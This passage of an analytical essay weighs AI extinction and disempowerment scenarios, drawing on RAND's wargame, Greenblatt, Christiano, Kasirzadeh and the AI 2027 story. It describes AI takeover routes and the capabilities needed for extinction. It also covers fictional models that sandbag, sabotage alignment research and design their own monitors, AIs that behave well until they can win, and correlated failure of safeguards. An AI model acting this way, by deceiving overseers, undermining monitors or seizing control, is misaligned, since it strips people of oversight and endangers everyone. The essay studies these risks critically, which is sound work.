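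Pathogens came closer to being an extinction threat. Vermeer thinks somebody could probably design a combination of them that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too. The report, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length, is more cautious. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out.

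The third method was to overheat the planet. Carbon dioxide would not be enough, because people could move toward the poles. But factories can make far more powerful greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere habitable. The team accepted this as a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, but was unsure what AI would contribute.

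According to the team, an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

The list includes a lethal objective, and the team concluded that extinction was not plausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". That actor could be an AI, and Vermeer thinks developers might unintentionally create one with all four capabilities.

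The team argues that extinction would require intent because somebody would have to go after the last survivors of a pathogen, or hide the factories producing greenhouse gases from people who would close them. Both reasons assume that people can still escape or resist, so they are much weaker if an AI already controls the factories and the whole planet is becoming uninhabitable.

### Why the last survivors matter

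If a disaster kills a fraction f of a population of N people, then

survivors = N × (1 − f)

A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. One that killed 99.9999% would leave 8,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

For a disease, f is the share of people it reaches multiplied by the share of those who die. A disease that kills everyone it infects but misses one person in 10,000 still leaves 800,000 alive. Making it deadlier would not reduce that number, because the survivors never caught it. Nothing steers an accidental epidemic toward a remote island after it has run out of people to infect elsewhere.

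Humanity's survival would depend on where the survivors were as well as how many there were. If one person in 10,000 survived in every place, a city of a million would have 100 people left, most of them strangers to each other, with no working water supply. If the survivors were instead whole communities that had avoided infection, they would have families, tools and food. An epidemic is more likely to leave whole communities, which is better for the species.

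Combining disasters quickly lowers the number of survivors. Two independent causes that each spared one person in 10,000 would leave about 80 people. But real causes are seldom independent, since an island that a disease fails to reach is probably not a nuclear target either. The RAND team suggests that an attacker could fire nuclear weapons at any population centres that survived a pathogen, but that scenario requires someone to aim at extinction.

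The team also warns that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so humanity might die out even if a viable number of people survived the first disaster. This could happen without anyone aiming to kill, but only if the next catastrophe reached the scattered groups before they recovered. Recovery would be slow. At 1% growth a year, 800,000 people would take about 230 years to become 8 million.

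### From disaster to extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a series of barriers that could stop a misaligned system from causing an existential catastrophe. Developers might align the system, notice the problem in tests, restrict its access, or decide not to deploy it. If all of that fails and a disaster begins, anyone who argues that humanity would die out must still explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would also fail. The table shows how these four requirements apply to an accidental pandemic and to a machine-run industry that keeps growing after people lose control of it.

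| What must fail | Accidental pandemic | Uncontrolled machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Quarantines, vaccines and treatments all fail | People no longer have the power to close the factories |
| Survival | The disease reaches every island, ship and remote settlement | Heat, pollution or loss of sunlight affects the whole planet |
| Adaptation | Nobody is immune, and no group stays isolated for long enough | Shelters cannot keep up with conditions that go on getting worse |
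| Preservation | The last survivors have too few children, or a later disaster kills them | Neither people nor the AI maintain a place where humans can live |

In the pandemic, each row requires more bad luck, and the disease becomes less of a threat as it runs out of hosts. In the machine industry, the rows have a common cause, because people cannot stop the growth and it keeps making things worse. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against treating barriers as independent when they rely on the same institutions or infrastructure. Multiplying four small probabilities would therefore underestimate the risk from the machine industry, though it might be roughly fair for the pandemic.

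Extinction also differs from collapse because it is irreversible. Survivors of a collapse can rebuild institutions even after decades of disorder, but extinction leaves no one to rebuild them. Efforts to preserve humanity therefore have to succeed while some people are still alive.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such threats, objected that RAND had looked at the wrong first step. People who seize power rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the population. Humanity would avoid extinction if that same fraction survived. The group argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

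This is a good objection to a study that considers only direct attempts to kill everyone. An AI in control would not need to hide chemical plants, and it could take its time looking for the last survivors. The Dutch example is less useful for judging whether a takeover would last, because the Netherlands was free again five years later. Other countries had kept fighting, and for a takeover of the whole world to last, it would have to leave no such allies.

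Unlimited time makes extinction easier to carry out, but it does not give an AI a reason to do it. *The Economics of p(doom)* offers a way to see how much time alone can do. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), m(t) is the danger of extinction at time t after an AI takeover, and the chance that humanity is still alive at time t is

M(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ m(s) ds)

A small danger that never goes away is worse in the long run than a larger one that fades. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. If the risk starts at 1% a year but halves every 50 years, humanity has about a 49% chance of surviving indefinitely.

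The argument from unlimited time works if the AI wants people dead, or if something it does keeps endangering them. It doesn't work for an AI that wants people alive, which might even protect them from asteroids and epidemics. The argument can also work for an AI that stays indifferent to people, but then whoever makes it has to identify the continuing danger.

### Extinction as a side effect

The scenario usually proposed is that an AI competes with people for something they need to live. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a fully indifferent superintelligence would use the energy in living things and in the Sun because it could do more with that energy than without it. He adds that it might kill people to stop them building a rival superintelligence. In that case the AI would intend to kill people, though only as a means, so their deaths would not be a side effect.

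In a reply to Soares, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers a ruined climate much more plausible than an AI enclosing the Sun. Factories and computers turn the energy they use into heat, and Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space. In the simplest model,

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + h)^¼

where temperatures are in kelvins and h is the extra heat as a share of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. People currently use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so h is tiny. If energy use grew 600-fold, h would be 0.1 and the average surface temperature would rise by about 7 °C.

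| Yearly growth in energy use | Years until waste heat adds 7 °C | Years until the average surface reaches 100 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 640 | about 930 |
| 10% | about 67 | about 98 |
| 30% | about 24 | about 35 |

These rough figures leave out feedbacks, such as extra water vapour, that would speed up the warming. The first row is consistent with *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), which estimates that growth of around 1% a year would bring dangerous heating within about 1,000 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the point at which the surface reaches 100 °C the "Kelvin Limit" and argues that more efficient technology cannot overcome it. People would die out well before the surface got that hot, unless something kept them cool.

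The calculation applies to energy from fuels and nuclear reactions. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, since Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. Industry could also leave the planet. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests putting data centres in space, where they could radiate their heat away from Earth, but notes that a Dyson sphere, a structure around the Sun that collects its light, would leave less sunlight for Earth. No law of physics forces an AI to make Earth too hot or too cold for people, but the safer arrangement requires some sacrifice, and the danger is that nobody in charge cares enough to make it.

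An industry that kills people as a by-product also has to be able to run without them. Ajeya Cotra, in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, describes "self-sufficient AI" as AI systems with enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without human labour. AI Impacts thinks that until AI reaches that point, killing everyone would be suicidal because it would still depend on people. This dependence also limits accidental destruction, since a machine economy will stall as its human workers die. Long-lived greenhouse gases are an exception, because they would keep heating the planet after the factories had stopped.

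### How much would an AI have to care?

Sparing people would probably take very little of an AI's time or resources. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that keeping them alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

The earlier inequality shows why people still disagree about what the AI would do. An agent does harm when p × V is greater than w × H + K. After a successful takeover, nobody can resist, so K is close to zero. If we treat the gain from not sparing people as a billionth of V, people survive when

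w × H > V / 1,000,000,000

If w, the weight an AI gives human survival, is exactly zero, humans die however small the AI's gain. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with the French billionaire Bernard Arnault. An AI that left a gap in a Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of its energy. That is the same share as $77 of Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to purposes he has no interest in.

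Christiano accepts that the resources needed to spare people would matter to an AI that cared nothing for them, but thinks such total indifference is unlikely. Most human societies would spend a trillionth of their resources on many things, including the welfare of people they mostly don't care about. Soares replies that getting an AI to care even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI that liked something about people might also replace them with a version it liked better.

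Yudkowsky is right that the size of the solar system does not protect anyone by itself. But Christiano's argument about indifference seems more convincing, at least for systems that learn from human writing. Such a messy training process is unlikely to produce an AI that cares exactly zero about people, and even a tiny amount of care would be enough to save them. This argument only covers survival, however. An AI could keep people alive in a shelter while it boiled the oceans, which would leave them permanently disempowered.

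Greenblatt lists three circumstances in which a little concern for people would not be enough to save them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss, it might never get round to such a low priority, or several AIs might be racing one another. The race is the most worrying because protecting people would then require a much larger sacrifice. If two AIs have industries that double in size every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up half the size of its rival, a loss of far more than a billionth of its resources. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Some of those deaths would be deliberate, but others would come from AIs taking resources that people need.

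Greenblatt puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years of an AI takeover at about 25%:

| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% |
| An active wish to kill people, or do something equivalent to them | 4% |
| Killing in order to take or keep power | 5% |

Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, though the proportions are more interesting. On his estimates, well over half of the risk of extinction after a takeover doesn't depend on anyone wanting to kill people, which is nearly the reverse of RAND's conclusion. The two are compatible because RAND studied attacks on a world that people still controlled, while Greenblatt starts after they have lost control.

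Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that extinction could come as a side effect, without any takeover. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he describes "industrial dehumanization", in which companies automate one industry after another until the economy no longer needs people as workers or customers. People then die out from pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. In 2024 he gave extinction by this route a 50% chance, in addition to a 35% chance of extinction from an early loss of control, and expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

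Critch doesn't derive these figures from a model, and they are far higher than most estimates. His scenario also depends on human attitudes. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humanity by machines and to gain power as it happens. They would foresee extinction without necessarily aiming at it, so the scenario requires influential people who are willing to let everyone die, even if nobody sets out to kill them. Everyone else would have good reason to stop them, so a slow change in the economy would lead to extinction only if people also lost the means to reverse it.

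### Where the scenarios end without intent

A nuclear war or an escaped pathogen could kill billions without anyone wanting extinction, and civilisation might collapse. The collapse would be irreversible only if hundreds of thousands of survivors or more failed to rebuild for as long as humanity lasted. Extinction would require later disasters to kill the groups that survived the first one. Both outcomes are possible, but the size of the original disaster doesn't by itself imply either. Secret production of greenhouse gases doesn't qualify as an unintended scenario, because hiding factories from the whole world would have to be deliberate.

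Humanity could die out without anyone aiming at it, but only if machines could run and expand their own industry and people could not stop them. The AIs would also have to give human survival almost no weight, or be competing so hard that they could not spare the resources to protect it. None of this requires omnipotence, or anything close to it, but people would have to remain powerless until the damage was complete. That could take a few decades if the industry grew very fast, or many centuries if it grew slowly. If the AI that took over cared slightly about human survival and faced no rivals, the most plausible outcome would be permanent disempowerment rather than extinction.

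## Does everything hang on one event or one mistake?

A successful takeover happens only once, but it need not come from a single mistake, just as a dam can burst in one night after twenty years of skipped inspections. The fact that it happens only once therefore doesn't support the critics' complaint that a single accident ends everything in these scenarios.

Some serious writers assume a single event. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" whose total effect is bad. The claim that everything depends on a single mistake is harder to find in the literature. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest, with an argument about mistakes that nobody will be able to correct.

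### The first critical try

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence with launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for years, but once it is in space they can't fetch it back to replace a valve. Their argument has roughly four steps:

1. While AI systems are too weak to take over, developers can watch them fail and fix what went wrong.
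2. At some point, one or more systems will be able to take over if they try.
3. If alignment fails after that point, people may have no chance to correct it.
4. Developers will have tested their methods only on weaker systems, so the methods must work the first time on a system that could take over.

The "first critical try" is the first attempt to align an AI system at which failure is irreversible. Developers may have aligned hundreds of weaker systems before then.

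Gradual progress does not remove the problem. In a comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky describes a Before, in which people can learn from their failures, and an After, in which "failure kills the observer". Lessons from Before still have to hold in After. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that developers will therefore have to rely partly on a theory of how artificial minds work, and he thinks no mature theory exists.

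Lessons from weaker systems might not carry over because the AI's incentives change. A weak AI that wanted power would have good reason to behave well, since a failed rebellion would get it retrained or shut down. Once it could win, it would have less reason to behave, even if its goals had stayed the same, so developers could learn very little from its earlier good behaviour.

How closely an AI takeover would resemble a single accident depends on how AIs become able to take over. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, a 2024 essay by Carlsmith, distinguishes four possibilities. One AI might be able to take over alone, or several might if they coordinated. Many AIs might also disempower people without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period or over a long one. The case of a single AI acting alone best fits the idea of a first critical try, one moment that people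 have to get right. Such a moment is hard to identify if many AIs gain power over decades.

### What can testing catch?

Pinker answers that engineers build technology step by step and test it as they go. In *Enlightenment Now* he quotes Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down; they just call it building bridges. On this view, an AI that ignores what people want doesn't work, and its makers will notice and fix it long before anyone puts it in charge of anything important.

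In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. They expect the spread to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work and safety-critical industries have to be cautious. Factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will give an AI real power only after it has proved reliable where less is at stake, so a system that took its instructions too literally would fail early and do little damage.

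This argument works well against the paper-clip machine but is weaker against an AI that behaves well until it has power, because such an AI would build up a record of reliability. Slow adoption by other industries also offers little protection if the danger begins inside an AI company, which doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change their procedures. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system, and the company noticed the breach only months later.

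Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about learning beforehand. Developers might catch an AI in a failed takeover attempt and study it. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones, as they did with the moon landing. Two months before that landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed nearly everything except the last 15 km of the descent. But Carlsmith thinks the central worry about AI is that developers may have no equivalent of Apollo 10, because they can't safely give a system a real chance to take over to see what it does.

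The two sides disagree about whether the tests all have the same weakness, which matters much more than the number of tests. Suppose a scheming AI has an independent 1% chance of giving itself away in each test. Its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be about 1 in 23,000, and Pinker would be right to trust testing. But if the AI can always tell a test from the real thing, it passes all 1,000 and the developers learn nothing from the results.

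The evidence supports both sides. Anthropic found blackmail in its experiments and had almost eliminated it from a new model within months, which is the process Pinker describes. But Dubiński and colleagues trained models that passed the standard tests and misbehaved when a prompt changed slightly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Coming from someone inside a lab, this suggests that testing is falling behind.

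More time to work with nearly human-level AI would help. In the comments on *The Problem*, a statement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case, one reader argues that three years of such work would make a takeover look about a third as likely. Another replies that nobody can model such a period with much confidence. The second reader seems right about the exact figure, but a longer period would still give developers more chances to find a test that works.

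### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025, describes a catastrophe that results from years of mistakes, although its ending is decisive. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, one of OpenBrain's models. From then on, the company's leaders worry that any delay will let the Chinese company DeepCent overtake them.

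By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 ends up wanting to keep growing and learning, cares almost nothing about people, and quietly sabotages research that might expose this.

The researchers find that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that its reasoning involves deception and takeover surprisingly often. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government and the company form a joint oversight committee, which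 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and most senior American officials come to depend on it. In 2028 it makes a secret deal with DeepCent's AI, and each convinces its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both countries let AI run new industrial zones, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace agreement under which Consensus-1, a system they designed together, replaces them both. People live in luxury until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills them because they are in the way of its expansion.

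The table counts the main decisions people make along the way and a safeguard that fails at each one. Another reader might divide the decisions differently.

| Date | What people decide | What fails to protect them |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | To use Agent-3 to help align its successor | Training meant to make Agent-3 honest |
| September 2027 | To let Agent-4 handle much of OpenBrain's daily work and its cybersecurity | Agent-3, which checks Agent-4's code but is much less clever |
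| October 2027 | To keep using Agent-4, by 6 votes to 4 | The new oversight committee |
| October 2027 | To accept quick fixes and ignore further memos | The safety team's warnings |
| November 2027 | To give Agent-5 more autonomy | A monitoring system that Agent-5 largely designed |
| November 2027 | To refuse China's offer of a pause | Diplomacy |
| 2028 | To release Agent-5 to the public | A safety review that asks only whether it would help malicious users |
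| 2028 | To take people out of the loop in the American military | DeepCent's AI, which understands the plot and joins it |
| 2029 | To replace both countries' AIs with Consensus-1 | International inspectors, who oversee the replacement without uncovering its goals |
| 2030 | To let Consensus-1 expand into areas where people live | Governments and media that the AI already controls |

That makes ten decisions and ten failed safeguards, so this story doesn't depend on one mistake. The committee's vote comes closest to being a single decisive mistake. In the *AI 2027* slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and humans stay in control, although a small committee holds most of the power. But even in the race ending, people have several more chances after the vote. As late as December 2027, they could probably still switch Agent-5 off if they tried.

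The story depends on ten decisions going wrong, but it is less improbable than a sceptic might think, because the decisions are far from independent. Fear of China affects most of the early ones, and Agent-5 advises the people who make the later ones, so the probability depends mainly on the first five or six. If each of the ten instead had an independent 80% chance of going wrong, all ten would go wrong only about 11% of the time. This exact sequence is still unlikely, as Kokotajlo and colleagues would agree, since they present it as one of many possible futures.

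The scenario would still be a catastrophe if Consensus-1 never released its biological weapons. People would survive, but they would already have lost any real influence, probably for good. That loss of control happens more than two years before the killing, without any single dramatic event.

### How the dates have moved

In the story by Kokotajlo and colleagues, extinction comes in 2030. Pinker jokes in his November essay that 2027 is only about six weeks away, but that was the year they thought artificial general intelligence was most likely to arrive. Even in 2025, their median estimates for its arrival were somewhat later.

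The AI 2027 forecasters at first moved their dates back, delaying their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half in July 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

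The forecast dates then moved closer again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasts shortened slightly further in August.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's report on Anthropic in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather use with no human researchers than use the world's best human researchers with no AI. They estimate that AI already speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even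 their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this speed-up by November below 4%.

Such a large revision in three months shows how uncertain these forecasts are, and the new one relies heavily on a single report. If the new forecast is right, developers will have less time to find and fix mistakes between one generation of AI and the next. The rest of *AI 2027* would still be no more likely to come true in detail, because faster research is not evidence of how a committee would vote.

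### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems we should expect many safeguards to fail in the same accident. His main example is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979.

A fault in a minor water system stopped the pumps that cooled the plant's steam generators. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the pumps' valves closed after maintenance. As pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A control-room light suggested the valve had closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

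None of these faults would have caused a disaster alone. Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. The first was interactive complexity, meaning that its parts interacted in ways its designers hadn't foreseen and its operators couldn't see. The second was tight coupling, meaning that events followed one another so quickly that there was little time or slack to intervene. He called accidents in such systems "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare. Adding safeguards can make things worse, since each is another part that can fail or confuse the operators.

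Organisations can fail in the same way. Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators made the same mistake of cutting back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged the company to warn other operators, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. Pinker is right that engineers learn from small failures, but the lesson also has to reach the people who need it. The ignored memos in *AI 2027* are therefore among its more realistic details. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went astray in much the same way.

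Critics of Perrow's theory point out that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled but have very good safety records. A normal accident also need not be a catastrophe. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

The technology outages of November 2026 include a larger example of tight coupling within one system. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that outages also hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack had caused the outages or that they were linked. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying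 to patch flaws that AI has found, and hasty patches can break things. The director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the security agency's outage, but that explains only one case.

### When safeguards fail together

A shared cause matters because it can make several safeguards almost worthless. Suppose an AI company has five safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all five fail together with a probability of

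0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that something disables all five at once in 1% of cases, and that they fail independently the rest of the time. The probability becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.01

or about once in 100 cases. That is a thousand times worse, even though each safeguard on its own is hardly less reliable than before. If the company adds five more safeguards with the same weakness, the risk stays at about 1%. It can halve the risk by making the shared cause half as likely.

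*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, 2025) checks seven methods for aligning AI against seven conditions in which they might fail, to see whether the methods share weaknesses. One condition is that AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly, and another is that a model learns early in training to fake good behaviour.

The three methods that are easiest to use with today's models have nearly the same weaknesses. In the first, people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. In the second, another AI does the rating, and in the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three could fail if a model fakes good behaviour or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, so using them together is much less reassuring than it sounds. They differ in how they could fail as models become more capable. People can't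 reliably rate answers far beyond their own skills, while an AI rater or a weaker supervisor might fail if the next model is suddenly much more capable.

Two other methods complement each other better. Having AIs debate in front of a human judge might expose a deceptive model, but could fail if the debaters secretly cooperated. Changing a model's internal activity directly avoids that problem, but might miss a model that had learned deception early. Dung and Mai base these conclusions on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call their analysis exploratory.

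A scheming AI would be a shared cause of failure, because it could look for weak points in every safeguard. In *AI 2027*, for example, Agent-5 undermines the system that monitors it. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, so it would badly understate the chance that they all fail. One safeguard that the AI cannot influence, such as a power switch under separate human control, would protect better than several that it can.

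### A catastrophe built from smaller harms

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks the debate has focused too much on decisive scenarios, in which a superintelligent AI can reach almost every important system and nothing slows it down. In her accumulative scenario, many ordinary AI systems each do limited damage in one part of society. The damage spreads and combines until a further shock causes society to collapse.

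Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, called MISTER after the risks it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the story, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

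Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets collapse, and people riot. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, and errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications make things worse. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The accumulative scenario still contains a large, sudden attack, but earlier damage explains the size of the disaster. In a simple model with invented numbers, a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 5 a year to AI-related harms and regains 3 through repairs. After 35 years it has 30 points left, so a shock of 40 points destroys it. It would have survived the same shock at the start, or later if repairs had kept up with the harms. The scenario therefore depends on damage outpacing repair for a long time.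 Kasirzadeh illustrates this but doesn't demonstrate it, and she proposes testing the idea with simulations.

A malfunction could also be the trigger. A report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something sets it off. That could be misalignment or a malfunction in a system with no bad goals. They argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because malfunctions would still happen occasionally, and they recommend giving AI systems only the permissions they need for each task. The MISTER scenario would still work if a software fault or a solar storm replaced the cyberattack, but without any trigger, society would stay fragile and not collapse.

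### Is it existential?

MISTER would certainly be a catastrophe, but Kasirzadeh needs a further argument to call it an existential one. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. The COVID-19 pandemic, for example, spread from one region and disrupted economies around the world.

The pandemic shows that a shock can spread quickly, but not that the world would fail to recover from it. International connections also helped people share vaccines and restart trade. Grey and Segerie note that researchers have argued a permanent collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

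MISTER also does not lead clearly to either of the other existential outcomes. Extinction would require the wars or pathogens to reach every surviving group, and the story does not explain how they would. Permanent disempowerment would require somebody or something to keep control afterwards, but the blackouts would shut down much of the AI and surveillance equipment that could do so. Survivors might be poor and in danger, but they would probably have more say over their future than people living under Consensus-1.

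The scenario passes the removal test for a severe global disaster, since it needs neither one fatal mistake nor a superintelligent AI, but as it stands it doesn't pass for an existential outcome. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her idea, accumulative catastrophic risk, and her evidence fits that version better. For the harm to be permanent, an accumulative scenario would have to include something that stops people from rebuilding. This might be easier to explain if the power stayed on and the AI systems kept working.

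## Can people lose control with no takeover at all?

People could also permanently lose their influence in a society that never collapses. The economy grows, the electricity stays on, and people hand over one decision after another because AI decides faster and usually better. Nobody seizes control, but at some point people can no longer take back the authority to decide.

### Christiano's two stories

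Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known early account of such a world. Christiano tells two stories about a society that uses AI widely without having learned how to make it pursue what people actually want. He offers them in place of the stereotype of a "powerful, malicious AI system" that surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage.

The measurement story, which he calls "going out with a whimper", begins with the fact that trial and error works only on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works. It can't learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick result would show whether the advice was good. Machine learning therefore helps much more with measurable goals than with others, and institutions already lean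 toward measurable ones.

| What people want | What institutions can measure | Where the pursuit of the measure may lead |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that serve their customers | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, theft |
| Safety from crime | Complaints, and how safe people say they feel | Suppressing complaints and hiding police failures |
| Laws that solve problems | Whether a law seems to help | Making the problems harder to notice |
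| Investments that change the world | Whether investors believe they have had an effect | Advisers who manipulate investors into believing it |

People would notice the early failures and fix them by choosing better measures or banning the worst manipulation. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to design the fixes too, and that AI would also be pursuing something measurable. Christiano doubts that everybody would ever agree that things had gone wrong. Many people really would be getting richer, and intellectuals would argue about whether AI-run companies were any worse than the old ones. States that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

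The influence-seeking scenario starts in training, which tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will score well, since doing a job properly is a good way to get more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour may only teach such a system to appear well behaved. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he worries because influence is useful for so many different goals. He is somewhat reassured that training changes systems in small steps, so a system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to fake them.

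At first the influence-seekers make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, for instance when an automated company takes the money and runs. If people are very good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into a larger response. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster creates conditions that the systems never met in training. Some of them fail, their failures disrupt others, and the influence-seekers stop cooperating because they now have more to gain from controlling what comes afterwards. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. People can't recover from it because they depend on the failing systems. It resembles one of Perrow's normal accidents, such as Three Mile Island, except that some of the components seek influence.

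This story can also end without visible destruction. Military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces don't carry it out. They try to respond, but the systems they rely on to do so have the same problem.

The measurement story requires no malice, no exceptionally powerful system and no decisive event. The influence-seeking story also requires no malice or omnipotence, but it does require AI systems that seek power, and it usually ends in a sudden breakdown, so it closely resembles a takeover. It doesn't require a conspiracy, though, because many separate systems could respond to the same opportunity at the same time.

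### Why institutions serve people

Both of Christiano's stories depend on AI that fails to pursue what people want. In the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough. They start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.

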